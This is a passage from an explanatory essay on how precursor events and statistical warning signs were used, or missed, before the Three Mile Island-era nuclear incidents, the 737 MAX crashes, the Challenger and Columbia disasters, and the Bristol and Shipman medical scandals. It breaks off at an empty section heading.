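The NRC's search for other events like Davis-Besse became the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. According to an NRC summary, the programme grew out of a recommendation by the Lewis Committee, which had reviewed the Reactor Safety Study. It used licensee event reports, which plant operators have to file when, for example, safety equipment fails.

The programme's first study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), screened summaries of about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. According to minutes of a 1983 NRC meeting, 529 went on to detailed review. For each of these, the reviewers reconstructed what had happened, examined the design of the affected systems, and identified the accidents in which the plant would have needed those systems. They kept 169 events as precursors, fewer than 1% of the reports.

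The reviewers applied the same criteria to every report, and nearly all of the events had ended harmlessly. But they did their review after Three Mile Island, so they already knew how dangerous a stuck relief valve could be.

### How to score an event that ended safely

The programme scores an event by its conditional core damage probability, the probability that the core would have been damaged given what had already gone wrong. Analysts start with a model of all the ways a plant could reach core damage. They set the probability of each failure that happened to 1, leave the remaining equipment and people at their usual failure rates, and add up the probabilities of the routes that still lead to damage. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2021) describes the result as the remaining distance to core damage.

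In an invented example, a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. The plant has two diesel generators and needs only one of them. Each fails 2% of the time, and if both fail, there is a 5% chance that nobody restores power before the core overheats. The conditional core damage probability is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 50,000. If one generator was already out for repair, the probability is 1 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. The two storms could look identical in a news report, since the lights stayed on in both, but core damage was 50 times more likely in the second.

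Real models are far larger. The one Ayoub and colleagues built for pressurised-water reactors has more than two million cut sets leading to core damage. The calculated probability also depends on how often backups fail together, for example because the same technician serviced both badly. Ayoub and colleagues assume that such shared causes account for 2% to 20% of failures within a safety system. If 5% of generator failures in the example disabled both generators, the probability for the first storm would more than triple, to about 1 in 15,000.

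Some precursors are hidden faults that no emergency exposed. For these, the NRC calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the time it lasted. At the Catawba plant in 2024, for instance, a part that controlled the ventilation of a generator room had failed, and the NRC counted 274 days of exposure. The same year, an operator at Watts Bar closed the wrong valve while the parallel system was down for maintenance, which disabled a whole safety function. The operator reopened the valve after four minutes, and the NRC did not count the event as a precursor.

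The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts a hidden fault as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. An event that disrupts a running plant is a precursor if the resulting probability of core damage is at least one in a million or the probability if the same plant lost its normal cooling beyond recovery, whichever is higher. The NRC calls a precursor important if its value on the relevant measure is at least one in 10,000.

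On 24 July 2024, Unit 1 of the South Texas Project lost grid power. The reactor shut down automatically, and its emergency generators and backup water pumps started. The NRC scored the event at 4 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 250,000, and classed it as a precursor. Four months earlier, a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana had caught fire and burned for 41 minutes, cutting off part of the plant's outside power. That event scored higher, at 6 × 10⁻⁶, but fell below Waterford's own threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the NRC did not class it as a precursor. The number of precursors in a year therefore depends partly on where the NRC sets the thresholds.

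### The dispute over the first estimates

The first study also combined its precursors to estimate how often American reactors would suffer severe core damage. The top of its range was 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, or about one accident every 220 reactor-years. The United States had about 70 reactors at the time, which made this roughly one every three years.

The nuclear industry objected that the estimate was too high. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry had founded after Three Mile Island, reviewed the study in September 1982. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) followed five months later with *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, although they worked for Science Applications, which was also helping to develop the programme's methods. An NRC paper acknowledged that the peer review had raised substantive questions about the absolute values. It described the method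 as most reliable for identifying important accident sequences and less reliable for estimating how often accidents happen.

One reason for caution is that three events dominated the estimate, and one of them was Three Mile Island itself. A single accident in slightly more than 400 reactor-years gives a rate of nearly 2.5 × 10⁻³ without modelling any precursors, which is about half of the study's highest figure. The other two were a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California in 1978 and a cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975. The summary does not list Davis-Besse among the three, although it was the event that most resembled the accident. An analyst ranking every event by danger in 1978 might well have put Davis-Besse behind Rancho Seco and Browns Ferry, neither of which led to a meltdown elsewhere.

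Later experience makes the industry's objection look stronger. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without a severe accident, whereas the study's highest rate implies about 18. The estimate may still have been right for the 1970s, because Three Mile Island led the industry to retrain operators, rewrite procedures and redesign control rooms.

The programme changed its method in response to comments on the first study. The next study, *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, covered 1980 and 1981 and found 58 precursors, or about 29 a year, compared with 15 a year in the first study. The different method and the larger number of reactors make it hard to tell whether plants had become more dangerous.

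### What the programme finds now

American nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to Hunter. Initial screening removed 141, and detailed analysis of the rest identified nine precursors. An NRC inspection found a tenth, a generator failure at Waterford, which a search of the plants' own reports would have missed because the plant had not filed one on it.

From 2015 to 2024 the programme found 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since it began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A simple count would give each of these two the same weight as a faulty ventilation control.

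Hunter found no statistically significant increase in precursors over the decade and takes this as a sign that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. The numbers are too small for this to be strong evidence. Even a rise from 30 precursors in the first five years to 44 in the second would not have been significant at the usual 5% level in a simple comparison of the two periods. Hunter also notes that 16 precursors in the last three years involved emergency diesel generators, matching the highest three-year total in the programme's history.

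The scores are also hard to check. Even if each of the 74 precursors had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, the expected number of accidents would have been less than 0.1. The absence of accidents is therefore compatible with the NRC's scores and with scores many times higher. The programme has largely solved the problem of looking only at failures, but its scores come from a model of the plant, and there are too few accidents to test that model. The NRC released its next report, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report*, in June 2026.

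### The flight before Lion Air 610

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly indicated that this angle was too high, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

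On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted a replacement sensor to a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, eventually cut power to the motor that moved the tail and flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the tail by hand.

Indonesian investigators found that the captain's maintenance entry covered the faulty speed and altitude readings but didn't mention the switches that had saved the flight. It also omitted the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall and had been active for most of the journey. Mechanics worked on the problems he had listed and returned the aircraft to service. The next morning it took off as Lion Air flight 610. The new crew faced the same fault without knowing what had worked the night before, and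 the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

As at Three Mile Island, someone had already found the right response, and the next crew was not told. But only one night separated the two flights. An international safety programme could not have analysed the first flight in that time, though a fuller entry in the aircraft's log might have kept the plane on the ground.

### A warning with a number attached

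The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reacted quickly, issuing an emergency directive on 7 November that required pilots to respond to this kind of fault by cutting power to the tail motor. Boeing began to rewrite the software, and the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying in the meantime. In December, FAA staff estimated that leaving the design unchanged could lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which they expected to grow to some 4,800 aircraft. The estimate became public a year later, at a hearing of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

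The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes was a weaker reason to ground the aircraft than it sounds, because most of those crashes would have come decades later. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, the estimate would mean about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Airlines had roughly 350 of the aircraft at the time, and about three months passed before the second crash. At the FAA's rate, the chance of a crash in those three months was only about 1%.

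Whether 1% was acceptable depends on the standard. Suppose losing an airliner with 150 people on board is equivalent to losing $2 billion. A 1% chance of it would then justify spending up to $20 million on prevention, much less than the cost of grounding 350 airliners for three months. Aviation regulators normally use a stricter standard, under which a failure that would destroy an aircraft should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. At 3,000 flight hours a year for each aircraft, the FAA's estimate works out to about one crash in 29 million hours, more than 30 times the limit.

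The estimate may also have been far too low. The 737 MAX had already crashed once in its first 17 months, when the fleet was much smaller. A single crash is a poor basis for calculating a rate, but it should have made a figure as low as one in 9,600 aircraft-years look doubtful. A small chance that an estimate is badly wrong can account for most of the overall risk. If there was a 10% chance that the true risk over those three months was 40%, and a 90% chance that it was 1%, the overall probability of a crash was about 5%.

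Much also depended on how pilots would respond. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 gave false readings soon after take-off, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. The crew cut power to the tail motor, as the directive instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail by hand. The power later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, and the FAA did so on 13 March.

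Sending the warning to more people would probably not have prevented the Ethiopian crash, because the FAA had already told airlines what pilots should do. The crew had that instruction, but following it did not save them. The FAA could have protected them only with a stronger precaution, such as grounding the aircraft until Boeing had fixed the software. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators lacked an instruction they needed, which engineers had already proposed.

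## The space shuttles Challenger and Columbia

Three Mile Island and the first 737 MAX crash each followed one earlier event that closely matched the accident. The space shuttle had years of such events. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last launch in January 1986, and hot gas had damaged the kind of seal whose failure destroyed Challenger on several of them. Before the loss of Columbia in 2003, foam had fallen from the shuttle's fuel tank on most of the flights with images clear enough to show whether it had. With this many flights, it is possible to count how often each warning sign appeared without an accident.

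### The night before the launch

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in steel segments. Workers joined the segments at the launch site, making six "field joints" per flight. Two rubber O-rings in each joint kept the burning gas inside. The primary ring had to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition, and the secondary ring was meant as a backup. As the pressure rose, the joint opened slightly and the rubber had to spring back to fill the gap. Cold rubber is stiffer and springs back more slowly.

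On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected temperatures in the 20s Fahrenheit (below −1°C) for Challenger's launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. That flight, in January 1985, had returned with jet-black soot behind the primary rings of two joints.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) later took testimony about the call. On the call, someone had objected that an October 1985 flight also had soot behind a ring, although its joints were at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the hardware, replied that the cold flight's soot was much worse. NASA asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Few people at NASA could have quantified it either. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger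 Disaster* (1989), an article on the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis, quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying that "statistics don't count for anything".

George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers then talked privately for about half an hour and withdrew the advice. Robert Lund, who had presented it, testified that they had ended up trying, and failing, to prove that the motor would not work. Challenger took off with its joints at about 31°F (−1°C). Gas burned through a joint in the right booster, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

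### Counting the undamaged flights

The Rogers Commission found that the managers had looked for an effect of temperature only among flights with O-ring damage. Seven flights had returned with damage to field joints, meaning erosion, soot behind a ring or signs of heat. Their temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. *Examples and applications*, a chapter of a statistics text, explains that people left out the flights without damage because they thought those flights carried no information about temperature.

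The commission's list of flights shows what this omission hid. The table excludes one mission whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.

| Joint temperature | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 |

The link between temperature and damage is hard to see without the undamaged flights, all of which were warm. The seven damaged flights were split almost evenly between cold and warm. But all four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 250.

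Looking only at flights with O-ring damage is selection on the outcome, with cold as the warning sign. Cold had a sensitivity of only 57%, because three of the seven damaged flights were warm, which is why the 75°F flight seemed such a good counterexample on the call. But cold also had a false-positive rate of zero, which nobody could have learned from the damaged flights alone.

The figure of 1 in 250 somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because it uses a dividing line between 63°F and 66°F that is easiest to choose after seeing the data. But the concern about temperature predated the accident. Thiokol had told NASA in February 1985 that cold made gas more likely to get past a ring. It then tested how well the rubber sprang back when metal plates moved apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained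 contact when the test ended after ten minutes. The test supported the engineers' explanation, but they couldn't use it to determine the temperature at which the danger began, because most flights near 75°F had returned with their field joints undamaged.

The leak test was a rival explanation. Before launch, workers checked each joint for leaks by pumping gas between the two rings. This could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and hot gas could later shoot through the holes. In February 1984 NASA raised the test pressure for field joints to 200 pounds per square inch, and all four of the cold flights came after that change. Like company size in the refund example, the higher pressure might therefore have produced a pattern that seemed to have another cause, in this case cold.

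Splitting the flights by date makes this unlikely. All eight flights inspected before the change were warm, and one had field-joint damage. Of the 15 inspected after it, all four cold flights had such damage, but only 2 of the 11 warm ones did. The higher pressure thus made little visible difference to warm flights, and cold flights had damage much more often than warm ones tested at the same pressure. Pressure may still have mattered in the joints connecting the boosters to their nozzles, where the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then 88% as NASA raised the test pressure in two steps.

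### How dangerous 31°F was

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a reanalysis of the 23 flights with recovered boosters. They used logistic regression, which estimates how a probability changes with some other quantity. If p is the probability that a field joint is damaged at temperature t, the model is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

and the analyst chooses the values of a and b that make the observed damage most likely. A version of the calculation in *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* gives a = 5.085 and b = −0.1156. Each extra degree then lowers the odds of damage by 11%. The predicted probability for each joint is 14% at 60°F and 82% at 31°F.

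A damaged ring did not usually cause the loss of a shuttle, so Dalal and his colleagues also estimated the probability that a field joint would fail catastrophically. Their estimate was at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F.

The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, written after the accident to suggest better methods to NASA, shows where such a figure comes from. It breaks the failure of a joint at 31°F into steps:

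| Step | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Hot gas erodes the primary ring | 95% |
| Gas then gets past it | 29% |
| The gas erodes the secondary ring | 29% |
| The eroded secondary ring fails | Unknown |

Nobody had data for the last step, because no secondary ring had failed in flight. Assuming the six joints behaved independently, the chance of losing at least one was about 5% if that step had a probability of 10%, and about 22% if it had a probability of 50%. Boisjoly had written in July 1985 that if the primary ring in a field joint failed to seal, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, which is closer to 50%.

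The estimates also depend on extending the curve far beyond the data. Challenger's joints were at 31°F, 22°F colder than those on any earlier flight, and the earlier flights covered a range of only 28°F. There were no flight data on whether the curve kept the same shape below 53°F. For the first step alone, the committee's 90% interval ran from about 50% to 100%. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* contains another version of the data, and fitting it in the same way raises the predicted probability of damage at 31°F from 82% to 99%.

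Even so, the decision to wait did not require a precise figure. Suppose losing the shuttle and its crew was equivalent to losing $3 billion. Reducing the risk from 13% to 2% would have been worth $330 million, and reducing it by even one percentage point would have been worth $30 million, probably far more than the cost of waiting for warmer weather. The estimate for 60°F is also alarming, because it means a launch that met the engineers' temperature limit could still have carried a 1 in 50 risk of catastrophe from this one type of joint.

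### Ignored warnings or routine problems

The Rogers Commission described nearly a decade of warnings that NASA and Thiokol had failed to act on. In 1977 a pressure test showed the joints opening where Thiokol had expected them to close. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", and drafted two more memos for his superior to sign. The commission found no reply to them. In December 1982 NASA stopped officially counting the secondary ring as a reliable backup, but many managers still treated it as one.

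After serious damage on an April 1985 flight, the NASA manager in charge of the boosters, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to stop flights until engineers had either fixed the problem or justified flying with it. Mulloy waived it for six launches in a row, and the most senior shuttle managers didn't know it existed. Five days before Challenger's launch, a mistaken entry in NASA's tracking system marked the problem as closed. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that those senior managers would have approved the launch if they had known all the facts. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

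In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's own procedures and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She argued that the warnings had looked mixed, weak and routine when they arrived. In her terms, a mixed signal was followed by reassuring evidence, a weak signal was unclear or seemed unlikely to recur, and a routine signal was so frequent that people stopped finding it alarming.

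The commission's records contain examples of all three. After the first field-joint damage, in November 1981, the next six sets of recovered boosters had none. Six flights without field-joint damage also followed the cold flight of January 1985. Thiokol attributed the cold on that flight to the worst temperature change in Florida's history, so a repeat must have seemed unlikely. By the second half of 1985, damage to nozzle joints was normal.

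Vaughan called the underlying process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers find that a part is not behaving as its design predicted. They study the problem, decide that it is tolerable, and then judge the next problem against what they have already tolerated instead of against the original design. The O-rings went through several rounds of this:

| Date | What engineers found | What happened next |
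|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Joints opened under pressure in a test | NASA kept the basic design, with larger rings and thicker shims |
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | The top-level review for the next flight did not discuss it |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | NASA accepted up to 0.090 inches, because a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
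| January 1985 | Soot passed two primary rings in field joints, and heat reached a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and gas eroded the secondary ring | Mulloy imposed the launch constraint, then waived it |

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, because each flight that survived became an argument for accepting the same risk again. NASA concluded that the damage in April 1985 came from a ring that couldn't seal, which the leak test had missed at the lower pressure used on that joint, so it raised the test pressure for later flights. But the damage far exceeded the maximum NASA had predicted in its analysis. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that NASA was relying on a similar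 analysis for the field joints, so it should have doubted that one as well.

Vaughan's account is better than the commission's at explaining why so many competent people agreed to the flights. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable continuing to fly under conditions already experienced. But a signal that looked weak to the people involved could still contain a lot of information. The table of cold and warm flights requires no advanced statistics, and NASA and Thiokol had everything they needed to make it before Challenger's launch.

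The normalisation of deviance would be hard to use as a warning sign. Vaughan identified it in a programme that had ended in disaster, but engineers in successful programmes also learn to tolerate imperfections. The Titan III rocket, on which Thiokol had based its booster, provides a rough comparison. George Morefield, an engineer at another shuttle contractor, told Mulloy in March 1984 that gas had also routinely broken through the putty in Titan's test motors, yet more than a thousand of its joints had flown without a failure. Morefield still thought the shuttle's joints were more likely to fail, partly because their secondary rings might not always work. He reached that view by comparing the designs, since both programmes tolerated gas getting through the putty.

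### Foam on most flights

Insulating foam coated the shuttle's external fuel tank. A thick piece called a bipod ramp, shaped by hand, sat on each side of the struts that held the front of the shuttle. On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after Columbia's launch, foam came off the left ramp and broke through the front edge of the left wing, according to the investigation board's summary published by Spaceflight Now. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

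NASA's original requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle. Debris damaged Columbia on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, and workers had to replace more than 300 of its heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available imagery. After enough safe landings, NASA came to treat the resulting damage as a maintenance problem.

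Managers had left out the flights without damage when they considered the O-rings, but foam loss looked harmless because it had appeared on a great many flights that did not end in disaster. Including Columbia, only 1 of the 65 flights with visible foam loss ended in disaster, a predictive value of 1.5%. Foam loss was also visible on 64 of the 78 other flights with imagery, a false-positive rate of 82%. Even if foam loss preceded every disaster, its likelihood ratio would be only about 1.2, so managers could learn almost nothing from it about whether a flight was more dangerous than the last.

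As with the nine stuck valves before Three Mile Island, the safe outcomes did not prove that the risk was low, and every flight that shed foam may have been dangerous. Even if each of those 64 flights had a 4% chance of disaster, there would have been about a 7% chance of losing none.

Larger pieces of foam from the left bipod ramp were a more useful warning sign. The board confirmed such losses on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough images, including Columbia's last. One of those seven flights ended in disaster, which gives a predictive value of 14% and a likelihood ratio of about 12. These figures rest on a single disaster, and investigators had reason to single out ramp losses once they knew what had hit the wing. But NASA had already treated the ramp losses it noticed before 2002 as in-flight anomalies, a formal category for problems it had to resolve, or prove safe, before the next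 launch.

The last of these losses before the accident came on 7 October 2002, when a piece about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis. It hit the ring connecting a booster to the tank and left a dent 3 inches deep. NASA's photographic analysts recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly. Managers declined and instead asked the office in charge of the tank to find the cause and propose a remedy by 5 December. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's planned return. One shuttle flew safely between the Atlantis and Columbia launches.

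At the time, NASA knew of only four ramp losses. After the accident, the board had NASA review old images, which revealed two more. Four harmless losses were far too few to show that the next one would be safe, and waiting for more flights to learn more would have been slow and dangerous. After the accident, investigators fired foam at a wing panel and knocked a large hole in it, an experiment that NASA could have tried earlier. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* recounts that in 1988 NASA had at least offered an outside researcher the chance to study some of the shuttle's subsystems. The researcher chose the heat tiles after learning that the head of the mission-safety office and some astronauts were worried about them.

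### When the cameras were looking

Five of the seven known ramp losses happened to Columbia, which had flown only 28 of the 113 missions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board first wondered whether NASA had missed an obvious trend, but concluded that the pattern probably came from a difference in camera coverage. Cameras had captured the ramp on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions, but on only 47 of the 85 flown by other shuttles.

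The difference accounts for only part of the pattern. If losses were equally likely on every mission, the chance of Columbia having at least five of the seven would be about 1%. Counting only missions on which cameras captured the ramp raises this to about 5%. That is weak evidence that something about Columbia's flights made losses more likely, and the board made the comparison only after noticing the coincidence. The correction is still worth making because a shuttle without good pictures could easily have looked safer than it was. The board also saw missing information as common to Challenger and Columbia. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes its list, which includes a lack of trend analysis and images that nobody obtained.

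### Near misses that felt like successes

In an experiment published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions about risk, tested whether people learn the wrong lesson from a lucky escape. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a manager in a story about a space mission. Depending on the version, the manager's decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which luck prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure.

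In further experiments, participants controlled an imaginary Mars rover and decided whether to drive on in bad weather. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses had made the danger feel smaller, and that this feeling influenced people's decisions separately from the calculated probability of failure.

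The experiments fit how NASA talked about foam, but participants reacted to short stories and had none of the engineering data that shuttle managers had. Feeling safer after a near miss is also sometimes justified. Someone who knew nothing about foam, and considered every probability of disaster from 0% to 100% equally likely, would start with an estimate of 50%. After four harmless ramp losses, that estimate should fall to about 17%. It would be a mistake to focus on the drop and overlook that a 17% chance of losing a shuttle is still intolerable.

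In a 2012 paper, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. People took further risks after near misses that looked like disasters avoided, but became more cautious after those that looked like disasters that had almost happened. People could interpret the October 2002 strike either way. Atlantis had survived a hit from a large piece of foam, but the foam hit a booster fitting instead of the wing only because of the path it took.

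## Hospital deaths, Harold Shipman and drug side effects

NASA had only 24 earlier flights to learn from before Challenger. Medicine has far more data, because surgeons perform thousands of similar operations and family doctors look after thousands of patients, among whom the number of deaths each year is fairly predictable. Statisticians can therefore apply a warning rule to old medical records and count how often it would have flagged doctors who had done nothing wrong.

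Two British scandals prompted much of this work. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, unusually many babies died after heart surgery in the 1980s and 1990s. Harold Shipman, a family doctor (GP) near Manchester, murdered patients for more than 20 years, usually by injecting them with diamorphine, the medical form of heroin. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones.

### A score that rises with each death

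Checking a doctor's death rate repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If each monthly check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the checks were independent, a blameless doctor would have a 46% chance of setting off at least one within a year. The sequential probability ratio test, which comes from quality control in weapons factories during the Second World War, accounts for repeated checking.

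The test compares two hypotheses. Under one, each patient's odds of dying are what doctors would expect, and under the other they are R times as high. The expected probability of death, p, depends on how ill the patient is and what treatment the patient needs. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives the amount that each patient adds to a running score:

- if the patient dies, ln[R / (1 − p + Rp)]
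- if the patient survives, ln[1 / (1 − p + Rp)]

Each amount is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the measure used for the refund reports. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so the score measures how strongly the whole record favours the worse hypothesis.

The alarm limit is ln[(1 − β)/α], where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of missing a real increase. With α at 5% and β at 10%, the limit is ln 18, or 2.89, so the alarm sounds when the record is 18 times as probable under the worse hypothesis as under the normal one. The test also has a lower limit, here −2.25, at which it ends and the doctor is cleared.

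Suppose R is 2 and a surgeon operates on four patients:

| Expected risk of death | Outcome | Added to score | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Dies | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10% | Survives | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| 40% | Dies | +0.36 | 0.86 |
| 5% | Dies | +0.64 | 1.50 |

Three of the four patients have died, but the score is only about halfway to the limit. The sickest patient's death added the least to the score because it was the least surprising.

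A real alarm would usually take much longer. If every patient had an expected risk of 10% and the surgeon's results doubled the odds of death, about 18% would die and the score would rise by an average of 0.03 per operation. At that pace, it would reach the limit after about 94 operations. By then about 17 patients would have died, compared with nine for a typical surgeon, so even a well-designed alarm would come after about eight extra deaths.

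The basic test also works poorly for a doctor who starts well and gets worse, because early good results lower the score and later deaths must first offset them. *Debate* describes a variant, the cumulative sum chart, in which the score never falls below zero. However, this chart can never be used to clear a doctor, and if it runs long enough, even a doctor with normal results will eventually set off the alarm by chance.

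### When the alarms would have sounded

For the public inquiry, Spiegelhalter (1999) compared data on children's heart surgery at Bristol from 1984 to March 1995 with data from other specialist centres. In 2003 he and three colleagues applied the sequential test to operations on babies under one year old and found that it could have raised an alarm once the national register of heart operations for 1991 was published.

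The inquiry estimated that 30 to 35 more babies died after open-heart surgery at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical centre. The alarm could have prevented only some of these deaths, because nobody could have compared Bristol with other hospitals before the register's figures were available, and the figures for 1991 can't have come out before the end of that year.

The same 2003 paper tested the deaths of Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. The alarm would have sounded in 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and which doctors Shipman was compared with. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) gives the earlier date, the end of 1985. Of Shipman's 260 confirmed or probable victims, 196 died after that date, the first of them in January 1986. An alarm in 1997 could have saved far fewer, since police arrested him in 1998.

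Spiegelhalter later gave a slightly different figure. According to Ritchie's *Spectator* review of his 2019 book, he concluded that monitoring would have stopped Shipman by 1984 and saved 175 lives. These estimates all assume that someone would have investigated the alarm promptly and found the murders. In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a GP at a nearby practice, told the coroner she was worried by how many of Shipman's patients were dying. The police investigated and found nothing, and Shipman killed three more people before his arrest.

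There is good evidence that the deaths of Shipman's patients contained a real signal. Before the inquiry had finished examining individual cases, Richard Baker, a professor who audited Shipman's practice, compared the death certificates Shipman had signed with those signed by other local GPs. Baker estimated 224 excess deaths among patients aged 65 and over, close to the number of murders the inquiry later confirmed. But Spiegelhalter and Best point out that Shipman could have been detected only in theory, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual GPs' patients.

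### The other doctors with high death rates

The Shipman inquiry asked researchers at Imperial College London whether such charts could work for GPs in general. Paul Aylin and colleagues reported the results in *Following Shipman* (2003), which used deaths from 1993 to 1999 in five English health authorities and covered 1,009 GPs, including Shipman. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between GPs even after the researchers adjusted for patients' ages, so they also had to allow for health differences that the data did not record.

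The news report *Shipman repeat* says that 33 GPs crossed one alarm limit, which had a detection rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. These rates were calculated, because a 97% detection rate could not be measured directly with only one known murderer among the 1,009 doctors. A stricter limit flagged Shipman and 11 other GPs.

Five of the 11 GPs worked in West Sussex. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined the year in which each of them crossed the limit. Their patients died at 1.45 to 2.39 times the county's average rate, after adjustment for age and sex, probably because these GPs looked after many nursing-home residents. More than a third of the deaths were in nursing homes, and the GPs with the highest share of such deaths also had the highest patient death rates.

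Two experienced GPs then read the notes of 153 patients who had died. In 39 cases, neither would have been confident enough to sign the death certificate. Only 23% of these 39 patients had a medical history that pointed to the certified cause of death, compared with 84% of the rest. After further discussion, the investigators concluded that the notes were simply incomplete, partly because nursing homes may have kept their own records. If one of the five GPs had turned out to be a murderer, people would probably have cited these cases as missed warning signs.

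Billett and colleagues found no evidence of poor care, but they had no control doctors, and their reviewers knew which GPs were under investigation. They also acknowledged that care in nursing homes can itself be poor, so a high share of nursing-home deaths doesn't fully rule out poor care. In *An investigation into general practitioners associated with high patient mortality*, Mohammed, Rathbone and colleagues examined two of the other flagged doctors, both in the West Midlands, and also traced the high death rates to nursing homes.

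If the 11 flagged doctors other than Shipman were all innocent, the stricter limit had a false-positive rate of 11 in 1,008, or about 1.1%. The sample's predictive value of 8%, one murderer among 12 flagged doctors, is too high for GPs in general because the researchers deliberately included Shipman. At the same false-positive rate, the charts would have flagged about 295 innocent doctors over seven years among the roughly 27,000 GPs in England and Wales. If Shipman was the only murderer flagged, the predictive value would have been about 0.3%.

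Even 0.3% could justify a discreet check of the records, though suspending all 296 doctors would have been indefensible. Billett and colleagues put the cost of their investigation of five doctors at several thousand pounds. At £1,000 each, checking 296 doctors would cost about £300,000, a small sum if it stopped someone who was killing dozens of people. But the check would have to be thorough, because Shipman falsified patients' records and a quick reading of his notes might have cleared him.

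### Alarms in daily use

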